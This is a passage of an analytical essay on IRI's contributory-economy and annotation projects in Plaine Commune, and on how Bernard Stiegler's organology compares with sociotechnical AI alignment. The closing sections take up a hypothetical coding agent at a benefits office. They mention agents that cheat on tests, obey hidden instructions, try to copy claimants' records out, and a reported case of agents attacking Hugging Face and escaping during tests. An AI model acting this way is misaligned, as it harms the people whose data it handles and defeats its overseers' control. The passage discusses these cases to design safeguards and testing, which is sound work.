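The largest attempt to build the economic side of the project was the *éco*, a currency that people could spend only with participating shops and organisations in Plaine Commune. IRI, Plaine Commune and a consultancy called Odyssée founded the ECO committee in 2023 to run it, with IRI as chair. Much of the funding came from Solidéo, the public company responsible for building the sites for the 2024 Paris Olympics.

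One éco was worth one euro. French law requires the operator of a local currency to keep members' euros in a separate bank account, so that members can get their money back if the currency closes. Members who bought écos supplied these euros themselves, but the committee also wanted to give écos to people who did something useful, and each éco it gave away needed a euro from somewhere else. So the currency couldn't solve the problem of who would pay for contributions. IRI hoped to raise the money by getting funders to pay for measurable benefits to the environment and social life, and by using the data that members produced.

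According to IRI's *Rapport d'activités* for 2024, the currency had 650 individual and 105 professional members at the end of the year, and almost 27,000 écos were in circulation. Members made about 50 payments a week, averaging 10.75 écos each. That is about 540 écos a week, so an average éco changed hands only about once a year. If individual members made all the payments, each used the currency about once every three months on average.

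In the weeks before Christmas, payments sometimes rose above 200 a week. Plaine Commune had just offered each of its 2,100 employees a voucher for 30 écos, which may explain much of the increase.

The committee also tried to connect local organisations. In one case, a charity collected more than 15 kilos of old sheets, and a sewing workshop turned them into washable caps for kitchen staff. The plan was for 250 of these caps to replace 26,000 disposable ones in 2025 and avoid 60 kilos of plastic waste. An outsider could check these figures more easily than people's own reports of whether they feel capable.

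The committee launched its app in June 2024. By its last general meeting, on 20 June 2025, it had run out of money. A court ordered its liquidation on 18 December 2025. Ithake, the company that developed the app, also went into liquidation.

### Shared kitchens

In the shared kitchens, groups of neighbours cook large quantities of food together, split the cost and take the dishes home. In 22 sessions from January 2024, 128 people made nearly 1,000 portions, more than half of them vegetarian, at a cost of 0.70 to 2 euros each. The organisers, who worked with 15 other organisations, wanted the groups to order good ingredients together from local suppliers, so that regular cooking would also support local jobs.

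IRI says the orders for these portions put 8,000 écos into the local food trade. This is hard to reconcile with its other figures, because 1,000 portions at 2 euros each would cost at most 2,000 euros. The 8,000 écos may include payments to people who ran the sessions, or grants may have covered most of the cost of the food. If grants did cover it, the meals cost much more than the 2-euro figure suggests.

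Researchers from LEPS, a laboratory at Paris 13 university, observed some of the project's food workshops. They classified what people did as learning, socialising, culture and knowledge, and emphasised that some participants became "ambassadors" who encouraged others. Their observations give IRI's account some outside support, although LEPS was working within the project. The workshops also used tasting sheets to record how people judged the food, but the organisers entered too few of them on the project's website for a proper comparison.

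A kitchen like this could plausibly preserve the everyday know-how that Stiegler cared about. A researcher could test this by asking participants to plan and cook a cheap meal before their first session and again six months after their last.

### What people were paid

It seems that nobody in Plaine Commune ever received a contributory income of the kind the Internation Collective had proposed. IRI still wrote in its report for 2025 that the parents' work in the clinic should give them access to one under a future law.

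People did receive small rewards in écos, which IRI called a "prototype" of contributory income. The committee began offering them in May 2024 with money from the Fondation de France, a charity. People earned 10 écos for having an electrical appliance repaired, 7 for joining a litter collection, and 5 for eating a vegetarian dish at a participating restaurant. By the end of the year the committee had rewarded 20 actions with a total of 285 écos, equivalent to about nine days of an income of 1,000 euros a month.

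The rewards also had a different purpose from contributory income, which was meant to give people time to learn. Most of the rewards were for buying or giving away particular things. Someone who takes a toaster to a repair shop avoids some waste, but it is the repairer who uses the skill. Only the reward of 5 écos for taking part in a series of shared kitchens was clearly for learning something, and even that was closer to a discount than to a wage. We can therefore learn very little from what happened to the rewards about whether contributory income would work.

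### Lack of money and other causes

IRI blames the end of the éco on the loss of Solidéo's support, which was part of the Olympic legacy. This explains the timing well. Local currencies usually need subsidies at first. The Eusko, in the French Basque Country, covers about three quarters of its costs from members' contributions, but it took about ten years to reach that point and has some 5,000 individual members. The éco had two years to build an organisation and one year with its app.

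But some problems appeared before the money ran out. The committee admitted in 2024 that it had given out fewer rewards than it expected. Members could use their écos only if they agreed to convert at least five euros every month, a rule the committee copied from the Eusko, and many people found this too much of a commitment. Claiming a reward in the app was also confusing. A better design could have fixed both faults, so they don't count against the idea of paying people for contributions, but they do show that more money alone might not have been enough.

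The law was another obstacle. IRI now thinks that, under present rules, it would have to pay people through employment contracts with social security contributions. This would protect them, but contributory income was supposed to pay for work *outside* employment. Following the original design would probably require a special law, which the ministers' letter of 2016 didn't provide.

The shortage of money also reflected a weakness in the plan. The collective had counted on savings from automation, but the project never got access to any, and a group of towns has no obvious way to collect them. The project's money came instead from an Olympic building company, charities and government programmes, each with its own priorities and deadlines. Even if the workshops succeeded completely, they would leave open the main economic question of whether savings from automation could fund such a project.

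IRI sensibly concluded from this that any successor should spend less on developing a currency and more on the workshops and the fund that supports participants. The relative success of En Veille also supports this conclusion, since a group of parents who trust one another needs much less infrastructure than a currency does.

### What a fair test would need

Testing contributory income would require paying it to people. A government could invite applications and randomly assign applicants to three groups. The first would get the income and a place in a workshop, the second only the workshop, and the third the same income with no conditions. The trial would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two groups. At 1,000 euros a month per person, the two paid groups would cost 4.2 million euros a year, excluding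 workshops and staff.

The trial would have to last long enough for people to learn something, apply it in a temporary job and qualify for the income again, which probably means at least two years. The organisers would also need to decide in advance which skills to measure. For instance, car mechanics could convert an engine, and parents could let researchers check how long their children used a tablet. The people marking the tests shouldn't know which group anyone was in or work for the institute that ran the project.

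Such a trial would miss effects on the town as a whole. If a repair group taught its neighbours, people in the comparison groups might learn too, which would make the income look less useful than it was. To measure these effects, the government would need to compare several towns, which would cost much more. It could reasonably start with individuals and spend more only if the first results were promising.

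Comparing the three groups would be more informative than only judging whether the experiment succeeded. If people who only attended the workshop learned as much as those who were also paid, the money would be better spent on more workshops. If people with an unconditional income learned just as much on their own, there would be little reason for a local institute to decide which knowledge deserves payment.

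## Annotation and contribution software built at the Institut de recherche et d'innovation

IRI wrote software long before it began working with parents and cooks in Plaine Commune. Its first major program, from 2007, let people write notes on films. Since then it has worked on tools for lectures, town planning and student writing, and on a design for a social network.

IRI wants software to store what people think something means and help them compare their interpretations. This follows from Stiegler's view that stored memory can't interpret itself. Algorithms would look for places where people's notes agree or conflict, then suggest groups they could form or questions they could debate. Commercial platforms, by contrast, mostly store what people do, such as what they click on and how long they watch, to predict what they will do next. IRI also worries about losing rare interpretations,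 and cites Frédéric Kaplan's argument that machine translation reduces the diversity of language because it works statistically.

### Annotating films and lectures

Puig and Sirven described the film program, Lignes de temps ("timelines"), at a museum conference in 2007. When someone opens a film, the program lays out its shots along a line. Users can select a segment to go to that part of the film, then attach a written comment, a voice recording, a picture or a link. They can add more lines underneath, for example one for camera movements and one for moments that frightened them. They can also exchange, overlay and change their lines. The notes stay separate from the film, so people can share them without sharing a copy of it.

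IRI planned the first big public trial for an exhibition on the directors Víctor Erice and Abbas Kiarostami, which was to run at the Centre Pompidou from September 2007 to January 2008. Visitors would borrow a handheld computer and photograph each work before commenting on it, so that the software could match the comment to the work. At the end they could use one of eight computers to attach their comments to the films and read other people's.

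The other early users included critics, high-school film teachers and William Forsythe's dance company. The French national research agency funded a follow-on project for schools and film archives until the end of 2008, according to IRI. In 2014–15 a Paris seminar used the program to annotate a flute duet, following the instructions in Chemillier's *Petit récapitulatif des opérations de saisie des annotations sous Lignes de temps*. The program is free software. Its copyright dates end in 2014, and IRI's report for 2025 doesn't list it among current projects. There seems to be no published test of whether people who annotated a film understood it better than people who only talked about it.

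Polemic Tweet, from around 2010, did something similar for lectures. Audience members posted comments on Twitter and marked each one with a code: `++` for agreement, `--` for disagreement, `??` for a question, and `==` for a reference. The software synchronized the comments with a recording, so later viewers could jump to the moments when many people objected. IRI (2013) also took Polemic Tweet into schools and connected both programs with the philosopher Jacques Rancière's idea of a spectator who can offer their own reading of a film.

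Because the comments were public, people could see what others thought before making up their own minds. Hutchins's simulated networks settled on one interpretation too early when they were in close contact, and a lecture audience might do the same. Hiding other people's codes until the lecture ended would reduce this risk. The tool also relied on Twitter, which stopped giving outside programs free access in 2023.

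### Two readings of *Nosferatu*

IRI once put a version of Lignes de temps online with F. W. Murnau's silent film *Nosferatu*. Near the end, the vampire's shadow climbs the stairs to Ellen's bedroom. Suppose Ana marks 30 seconds of this scene and chooses the category "Ellen is a victim". Ben marks 40 seconds and chooses "Ellen is in control", because Ellen has read that a woman can destroy the vampire by keeping him until dawn, and she has opened the window to let him in. Their segments overlap by 20 seconds.

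An algorithm could score each pair of notes with a simple formula (an illustration, not IRI's own):

$$s=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\times d$$

The fraction is the time both segments cover divided by the time at least one of them covers, and *d* is 1 if the categories conflict and 0 if they don't. Ana and Ben score 20/50, or 0.4. Two people who both thought Ellen was a victim would score zero, and so would two people who marked different scenes. The software could then show Ana and Ben each other's notes beside the clip and ask whether they want to discuss it. Ana might go back and watch Ellen open the window, which she had missed.

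A recommender that maximises viewing time instead picks the video

$$v^*=\arg\max_{v}\ \mathbb{E}[T\mid v,h]$$

where *T* is how long the person will watch and *h* is what she has watched before. Ana finished a vampire film, so she will probably get another. What she thought of Ellen doesn't matter unless it helps to predict *T*, and she never hears of Ben.

The contrast is less sharp than IRI suggests, though. Proposing a discussion also means predicting that the two people will benefit from it. If a company judged the feature by how long people stayed on the site, the feature would soon favour the disagreements that make people angriest. So besides recording interpretations, the designers need a good measure of success, such as how often people revise a note or add evidence to it.

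The formula also works only because Ana and Ben chose from categories that someone had already marked as conflicting. IRI wants each group to be able to change its categories, which is sensible because a third viewer might think Ellen is both a victim and in control.

### A social network made of groups

Yuk Hui and the computer scientist Harry Halpin tried to apply the same principle to a whole social network. *Collective Individuation* (Hui and Halpin, 2012) objects that existing networks treat individuals as the basic units and relationships as simple ties between them. This approach dates back to the psychologist Jacob Moreno, who mapped people's relationships in the 1930s. Hui and Halpin started instead from Simondon's idea that people become who they are through groups.

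Hui and Halpin proposed a kind of social network that would put a user's groups and projects first, whereas Facebook has a new user begin by making a profile of herself. Each group would set its own rules for sharing and publishing its work, and could help redesign the software it used.

According to IRI's project page, *SocialWeb*, the international arm of the US Navy's research office funded the project, and an engineer named Julia Anaya was to build a prototype. The project does not seem to have produced a public network. Halpin and Lovink (2022), in *Another Social Network is Possible!*, date the work to 2011–2014 and call it an "obscure yet important episode" in Stiegler's career. In 2025 IRI was still describing what such a network would need.

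Dissent may not be easier in a group than on an individual profile. If Ben's film club decides that Ellen is a victim and publishes only that reading, and Ben disagrees, he is worse off than he would be with his own page. A network like this would have to let people publish a minority view or leave and take their notes with them.

### Designing a neighbourhood in a video game

Luanti, formerly Minetest, is a free game engine in which players build with blocks, much as in Minecraft. Since the 2020–21 school year, IRI has used it in workshops where young people from Seine-Saint-Denis redesign real places. For the first four years, the workshops took place in lessons, and architects, planners and technicians visited each school three to six times a year. Pupils worked on their own playground, nearby public spaces, and the Olympic athletes' village, which was to become an ordinary neighbourhood.

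The pupils first visit the site and ask the people who use it what they need. They bring pictures of imaginary places they like, such as those in films or games, and try out layouts with symbols on an aerial photograph. Then they build their design in Luanti, going back to the site to check it. Finally, they present it to residents, officials and experts, and a small panel picks the ideas that the real project could use within its budget. The software gives people something specific to disagree about, and they make the comparisons themselves.

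In 2025 the workshops continued at a school in Clichy-sous-Bois. NLnet, a foundation that supports open software, paid for new game features, and the French education ministry supported the community of Luanti users. In early 2026 the European Union's Erasmus+ programme accepted a follow-up project with partners in Albania, Finland and Croatia.

In its report for 2025, IRI describes pupils' presentations but names no square or playground built from their designs. It is helping the European project Pulse-Art develop ways to assess what participants learn. It has also proposed a tool that would count players' social interactions and their constructive and destructive actions, and estimate what skills they had learned. IRI distrusts this kind of behavioural data when commercial platforms collect it. The tool would use the data to summarise a session, not to sell anything, but a pupil who knows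 that the game counts destructive actions may be less willing to knock down a bad design.

### Testing students' written French

By far the largest project is écri+, a platform that French universities use to assess, train and certify students' written French. According to LIUM's *Evaluation, training and certification plan for improving the writing and reading skills*, it runs from April 2018 to March 2028 and is funded by a state investment programme. De Vogüé (2023) reports in *De l'analyse linguistique des enjeux du lire/écrire à la conception de dispositifs* that it began with 13 universities and had 28 partner institutions by January 2023. IRI develops the platform with two partners, including Pix, a French public body that tests digital skills.

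Students practise one skill at a time and can stop and resume when they like. Université Paris Cité's *Auto-formation en français avec écri+* describes a 36-hour course that covers 16 skills, from words to whole texts, and earns three credits. Teachers set tests, follow a class's progress and export the results, as Université Paris-Est Créteil's guide *Déployer écri+ dans son enseignement ou sa formation* (2025) explains.

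Little of this requires Stiegler's theory, because a test with right answers doesn't compare interpretations. One part of the project comes closer to doing that. For about five years, the écri+ team has collected short passages of student writing that teachers consider faulty, along with comments on what is wrong. The team chose comments because ordinary annotation gives each passage a single analysis, but two teachers may object to the same sentence for different reasons.

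The platform works, but its code has been hard to update. In 2018 the developers copied Pix's code and adapted it, hoping to add Pix's improvements as they appeared. Pix changed so quickly that each update meant rebuilding much of écri+. In 2025 IRI hired two engineers and started again with a separate platform that uses Pix's components. By the end of December it had a prototype with a working login page. Researchers at Le Mans are responsible for measuring the project's effects, but IRI's report for 2025 contains no figures on whether students write better.

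### Why most of the tools stayed small

Some of the causes are ordinary. The download page for IRI's *Lignes de Temps* program warned users that importing a film could take more than half an hour and that they could lose their work in a crash. IRI also depends heavily on project grants, which make it easier to start a new tool than to spend years repairing an old one.

Annotation also has a problem of numbers. Suppose a film has *m* passages, and each of *N* people annotates *k* of them at random. The average number of times two people annotate the same passage is

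$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{k^2}{m}$$

If each person writes notes on five of 180 passages, two people will choose the same passage less than once on average in a group of three, and about six times in a group of ten. A small group therefore gets almost nothing from software that compares notes, and may give up before it grows. A teacher can solve this by assigning everyone the same scene, which may be why Lignes de temps worked better in schools than on the open web.

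Wikipedia avoided the problem because it is useful even to people who don't contribute. Its editors also argue about interpretations, on a discussion page attached to each article, but readers can ignore the argument and just read the article. Lignes de temps was mainly useful to people willing to annotate, which takes far more effort than watching.

Organology suggests that écri+ also grew because universities gave it a place in their courses, with credits and paid teachers, so students had time to use it. Lignes de temps had no institution of that size behind it. But écri+ had ten years of funding too, and tests fit easily into the way universities already work. IRI could fairly defend the small scale of a workshop in Clichy-sous-Bois, since it wants local groups to run their own tools, but that defence doesn't work for a social network meant as an alternative to Facebook.

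Tournesol is an independent project with a similar complaint about platforms. Lê Nguyên Hoang and other computer scientists launched it in 2021, after Hoang had co-written a book on how to make AI reliably beneficial. Its users compare two YouTube videos and say which one people should see more often. They can also judge the videos on criteria such as reliability and clarity. An algorithm turns the comparisons into scores and limits how far any one person can move them. Tournesol is still a recommender, but it ranks videos by these judgments rather than by how long people watch.

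Hoang's group started from alignment and in effect tried to give the recommender a better objective. This is more practical than IRI's approach in one respect, because a viewer can use the recommendations without annotating anything. But a score doesn't show the reasons behind it. If Ana and Ben rank a video about *Nosferatu* differently, Tournesol can average their judgements, whereas Lignes de temps would keep both and show what each had noticed. A platform could use comparisons to choose what to show and annotations to help people discuss it.

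### Adding annotations to language models

IRI now wants to combine human annotation with language models. It uses the term *hyper-interpretation* for a synthesis of several people's interpretations, and proposes to combine a model's statistical summaries with human contributions and explicit categories. It wants users to be able to trace sources from data collection to the answer. Most of this is still at the planning stage. IRI has written a white paper and a manifesto for the "Clinique des IA", its planned clinic for people whose work AI has changed, and it scheduled the first workshops for the second half of 2026.

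In the hospital that automates its notes, such a system might draft the sentence "drinks socially". A trainee might mark it as accurate, while a senior doctor marks it as doubtful because the patient hesitated before answering. The software would save both marks and list the sentence for the weekly review, where the trainee would learn what she missed.

The supplier could train the model on these marks, or keep them in a database for the model to look up. If trained on them, the model would learn what doctors usually mark, so the senior doctor's unusual doubt might have little effect, and nobody could reliably trace a later answer back to her. A database would keep each doctor's judgement with a name and a reason attached. This fits IRI's aims much better, and companies already know how to build it. The model could still misreport a mark when summarising it, so doctors would need to be able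 to open the original.

The hospital could test this cheaply by planting errors in some practice drafts, then giving half the trainees the drafts alone and the other half the same drafts with colleagues' marks on other sentences. If the second group caught no more of the errors, the marks would not have taught them to read a draft more carefully.

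## Research and governance priorities, compared with sociotechnical alignment

Anne Alombert aims most of her proposals at AI technology and its owners, because an organization that uses AI has little influence over what the supplier builds. A hospital, for example, can decide only how its doctors use a language model. In her view, whether AI helps or harms people depends on what its designers built it to do and how its owners make money, as well as on how people use it. Alombert and colleagues discuss a tool she helped develop, which transcribes online videos so that researchers can search for a word and jump to the moment when someone says it. Researchers who use the tool still listen and interpret for themselves, whereas a chatbot based on similar technology might give them a ready-made answer without sources.

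### Small models on local servers

Alombert argues in *Pharmacologie de l’ « intelligence artificielle »* (2025) that developers should give up on artificial general intelligence and build local, frugal models for specific tasks, using controlled data. One of her examples is a model that the artist Judith Deschamps trained on her own conversations with elderly people, so that it could help them tell their life stories despite their illnesses. In the Avvenire interview, Alombert accepts that such models couldn't answer every question or serve millions of users, but she expects them to be more reliable and use much less energy. She also thinks people should decide together which tasks to automate, and why.

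Such models are technically feasible. Philippe Lemoine, who interviewed Alombert with Henri Verdier, points out that a model with three to seven billion weights can run on a personal computer. At half a byte per weight, seven billion weights take up 3.5 gigabytes.

An organisation with its own copy of the software would depend less on its supplier. The supplier couldn't change a hospital's software overnight so that it drafted shorter notes, and the hospital could keep using a version that worked. A 2016 French act already requires public bodies to preserve control over their information systems and the independence of those systems. European procurement rules also let a hospital insist on software that runs on its own servers, though the hospital can't favour a supplier just for being local.

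Small models do much less to protect skills, because a small model can still take over a narrow skill completely. The software that may have made Polish doctors less skilled at colonoscopy did only one narrow job. "Controlled data" can also be less controlled than it sounds, because developers often train small models to imitate large ones, and the small models may pick up the large models' faults.

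### A choice of recommenders

Alombert's best-developed legal proposal is *algorithmic pluralism*, which she worked on as a member of the Conseil National du Numérique. It would require commercial social networks to let citizens, media and institutions offer their own recommendation algorithms. A TikTok user could then have Tournesol choose her videos. A weaker version, the right to configure, would let her adjust the network's own algorithm. According to Alombert and colleagues, a French parliamentary inquiry into TikTok took up the proposal for pluralism.

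The European Union's Digital Services Act partly covers Alombert's proposal. It requires very large platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. But it doesn't require them to allow other parties' recommendation algorithms, so the full proposal would need a new law.

Most people would probably keep the default recommender, however many alternatives the law gave them. A political party could also offer a recommender that spreads propaganda, and whoever drew up a list of approved recommenders would have a good deal of power. Bluesky, which Alombert thinks governments could support, already lets users choose feeds built by other people. Researchers could study how many Bluesky users switch feeds and what they see afterwards, before a legislature requires larger networks to offer the same choice.

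She would extend some of these rights to chatbot users, who could see sources by default and choose how the chatbot addresses them. She also wants chatbots to stop saying "I", which she considers deceptive design because it encourages people to become attached to a product. A researcher could test this effect cheaply by giving half of a group a chatbot that says "I" and the other half one that never does, then comparing how attached the two halves had become after a month.

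### Paying for what people contribute

In *Le capital que je ne suis pas*, Alombert and Giraud (2024) look to commons and the contributory economy for an alternative to the present AI industry. As Alombert and colleagues explain, the book suggests that large generative AI companies should pay into a democratically managed collective fund, which could support good writing, contributory platforms and collaborative algorithms. Alombert prefers this to individual payments because paying every author would be complicated.

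A rough calculation supports her. Suppose a company with a revenue of 50 billion euros paid in 1 per cent, or 500 million euros. If that were divided among 100 million people whose writing it had used, each would get 5 euros. The same money could pay 10,000 people 50,000 euros a year to write and edit. Somebody would have to choose the 10,000, and the local institutes would face the same difficulty in awarding a contributory income.

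IRI suggests raising the money through collective bargaining or a tax on revenue that companies earn at the expense of jobs. The tax would be hard to calculate because it can be unclear which jobs AI has replaced. IRI attributes the 14,000 job cuts Amazon announced to automation, for example, but Amazon's chief executive said soon after the announcement that the cuts were not really driven by AI. A plain tax on revenue would avoid this dispute.

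European copyright law allows companies to copy works for data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out, so a company that respects opt-outs may owe authors nothing. A tax would avoid this problem. IRI also wants answers to be traceable to their sources. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but that isn't enough to trace an individual answer.

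### A clinic for distress at work

With its *Clinique des IA*, IRI wants to study people whose work AI has changed, using the methods of its clinic for parents. IRI thinks AI often changes work through small shifts in tasks, gestures and habits, which people may feel as unease before they can describe them. The clinic would hold group sessions, plus individual interviews for experiences that are hard to put into words. IRI expects the childlike question "And for you, what has AI changed?" to bring out a good deal. Participants, researchers and professionals would then analyse the accounts together and recommend changes to a particular workplace, including ways of working without AI.

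The clinic's premise could make its findings impossible to refute. IRI writes that AI produces "silent consent" and a kind of anaesthesia, so that people can't reach their own suffering. If a worker says she is content, the researchers could take that as a symptom. If she reports distress, the cause might be fear of redundancy or closer monitoring by her manager, and AI may have little to do with it. Interviews in a similar department without AI and records of sick leave and overtime from before the software was introduced would help separate these causes.

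The interviews would still be useful for finding out what to measure, because a nurse may know of a skill that the hospital's managers have never heard of and so wouldn't know to test. IRI's report for 2025 contains no results because the clinic still had to find funding and hold its first workshops.

### Alignment researchers who start from society

Alombert distrusts talk of aligning AI with moral values, objecting that people would first have to agree on the values (Alombert and colleagues). A company can align a chatbot with what it considers moral and still use it to capture teenagers' attention and show them advertising. She would start by discussing whether to offer teenagers the chatbot at all.

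Some people who work on AI safety make nearly the same objection. *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science* by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, argues that technical work on a model can't make AI safe by itself, because the harm also depends on who controls the model and what institutions surround it. Lazar and Nelson call for a *sociotechnical* approach, in which social scientists and the public help decide which harms count, and in which whether to build a system remains an open question. They don't say how to measure the harms. Alombert's objection therefore applies to companies that treat alignment as their own affair, but not to everyone who works on AI safety.

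Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe more of the method in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). To study misinformation, for example, they would measure how often a model makes false statements, whether its users believe them, and whether people across society lose trust in shared sources of information. They found that most existing tests cover only the model's output. They would make the model's developer mainly responsible for testing it, the company that builds the product for studying users, and outside bodies such as governments for studying society. The results would help these groups decide whether to release a system and what to change.

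These tests could show that a product works as intended, but what it is intended to do might be harmful. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Joe Edelman and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI can be perfectly aligned with the organisation that runs it and still do damage, because the organisation's goals may conflict with what other people value. The paper therefore proposes aligning institutions and AI systems together.

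Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good example, although it used no AI. From 2016 to 2019, the government used software to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second. The software spread her earnings evenly over 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while she was unemployed, and the government could demand her benefits back. The software did what the government wanted, but the government was using it to unlawfully demand money from hundreds of thousands of people.

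Edelman and colleagues think preferences and written rules poorly describe what people value. They want *thick models of value*, which would distinguish lasting values from passing impulses and take account of social relationships. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning appears to prefer more videos, but she may value being awake for her children. AI researchers would build these models with people who design markets and democratic institutions, and measure how well systems and institutions serve people's values. The results would help people decide what an institution, and the AI it uses, should aim at.

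Sociotechnical alignment is the alignment agenda closest to organology, but the two disagree about values. Edelman and colleagues need people's values to be stable enough to model. Stiegler would ask how years of using a recommender had shaped those values. Such influence makes modelling harder, but it is still worthwhile, because organologists also need to know what people want before they can say that a tool has harmed them.

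*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have had to serve people reasonably well because they needed people as workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does these jobs more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system rebels. Voting and boycotts will also lose force as people become less necessary. Oil-funded states already show part of this pattern, since a government that doesn't depend on taxes can more easily ignore its citizens.

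Kulveit and colleagues want economists, political scientists and governments to track how much the economy, culture and law-making depend on people. Governments would use the figures to decide when to limit AI in some role or tax its revenue. Their proposal is a serious challenge to organology, because people could keep all their skills and still lose their influence. For example, a programmer who can write excellent code by hand has little bargaining power if nobody needs her to do it.

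### A benefits office buys a coding agent

The table's example is a hypothetical French public office that pays housing benefit. Twelve programmers maintain the software that calculates each payment, and they have to update it every year because the law changes. The office is considering an AI agent that can read and rewrite the code and run the tests. Neither alignment researchers nor organologists seem to have published a plan for an office like this, so the table applies their ideas to it. The safety column also draws on research outside the sociotechnical agendas.

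| | AI safety and alignment | Organology |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Does the agent stay within its permissions? Does it cheat on tests? Does it obey instructions that someone has hidden in a document? | Who understands the benefit rules and the code now? How will junior programmers learn them? Who can change or withdraw the agent? |
| Measurements | The rate of forbidden actions in a copy of the system, including on impossible tasks; the share of planted errors that reviewers catch | How well programmers find faults and explain payments unaided, before the agent arrives and every six months; interviews about how the work has changed |
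| Safeguards | No access to claimants' data or live passwords; a short list of permitted websites; logs the agent can't alter; human approval of each change; a way to stop it at once | Paid time to write some changes unaided; monthly reviews with caseworkers; a fixed model version; a week each year without the agent |

The impossible tasks are there because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were facing tasks that some of them believed they couldn't complete. Even a long series of clean tests leaves a good deal of doubt. If the agent takes a forbidden action with probability *p* on each task, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is

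$$(1-p)^n$$

This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 300 clean tests, the office can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1 in 100. If the agent did 50 tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 100 would mean a forbidden action every two days on average. The office should therefore keep the agent away from the live system as well as test it.

The sociotechnical agendas add questions that tests of the agent can't answer. Weidinger and colleagues would have the office check whether claimants get the right amount, as well as whether the code runs. Edelman and colleagues would have the office examine its own targets, because if the ministry judges it by how much money it recovers, a faithful agent could help it build another Robodebt. Kulveit and colleagues would ask how many public offices could still change their own rules without help from the same few companies.

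The organologist's first job is to find out what the programmers know. One of them may remember why the software treats a student in a shared flat differently from a lodger, even though nobody wrote the reason down. Before the agent arrives, each programmer could spend half a day tracing a payment from the law to the code and repairing a planted fault. If the office first tests them a year after the agent arrives, it will have no earlier results for comparison.

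Junior programmers need the most practice, since programmers who learned with AI did worst at finding faults. Alombert and colleagues similarly argue that children need to learn multiplication on paper before they can use a calculator well. Verdier adds that French naval officers begin their training on a sailing ship, because sailors who want to control a technology should know its history. The case for learning multiplication may be stronger than the case for learning to sail. It would help the office to know which parts of programming people need in order to check the agent's work.

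Twelve people are too few for a reliable experiment. If six used the agent and six didn't, the office would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. An experiment in twenty offices with ten programmers each could detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, though the difference would have to be somewhat larger if colleagues influence one another. A ministry could organise this and would learn far more than from twenty separate pilots.

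French law gives the office another reason to preserve its programmers' knowledge. In 2018 the Constitutional Council ruled that when an authority makes a decision about someone by algorithm alone, it must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain in detail how it applied the algorithm to that person. If an AI agent has rewritten the calculation and nobody in the office understands it, which organologists would call a loss of knowledge, a claimant can go to court over it.

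### When the two sides disagree about the agent

Suppose the agent passes every safety test for a year, but the programmers now find half as many faults when they work without it. Human approval of each change has become a much weaker safeguard, but the safety tests give the office no reason to act. Organology is most useful here because it treats the reviewer's competence as something the office can lose, and makes the office responsible for organising time, pay and teaching to preserve it. Full-stack alignment also treats institutions as things to design, but it concentrates more on their aims than on how their staff stay competent.

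Now suppose the programmers are as good as ever, but the agent has tried to copy claimants' records to an outside server. The office should cut off the agent's access that day. Organology has no test that would have predicted the attempt and no method of containing it, and six months of workshops would be too slow a response. Alombert warns that AI agents are vulnerable to hidden instructions, but she uses this to argue for small models and doesn't propose a way to test the agents that companies already sell.

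Organology has even less to offer if AI improves quickly. Alombert and colleagues report her comparison with medicines, whose makers have to study side effects before they sell a drug widely. She asks why digital companies don't do the same. It's a fair question, and a trial of a chatbot in a few schools would be a modest requirement for a product that millions of children will use. But a drug stays the same after its trial, whereas a company can replace a model several times during one study, so an 18-month study of side effects would describe a product that nobody used any more. On METR's tests, a Claude model could complete tasks at least four times as long as a Claude model released nine months earlier could.

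Regulators could partly address this by requiring a short new test for each major version and a longer study for each kind of use. The office could require the same in its contract. Each new version would go back to the isolated copy of the system and get its permissions only after passing the tests. Several AI companies have safety frameworks that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of ability. These frameworks have weaknesses, since the companies write them and can change them, but organologists have proposed nothing comparable.

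No arrangement inside the office would protect it from an agent that escaped during its developer's tests, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. To reduce that risk, a government would have to give someone the power to inspect the tests.
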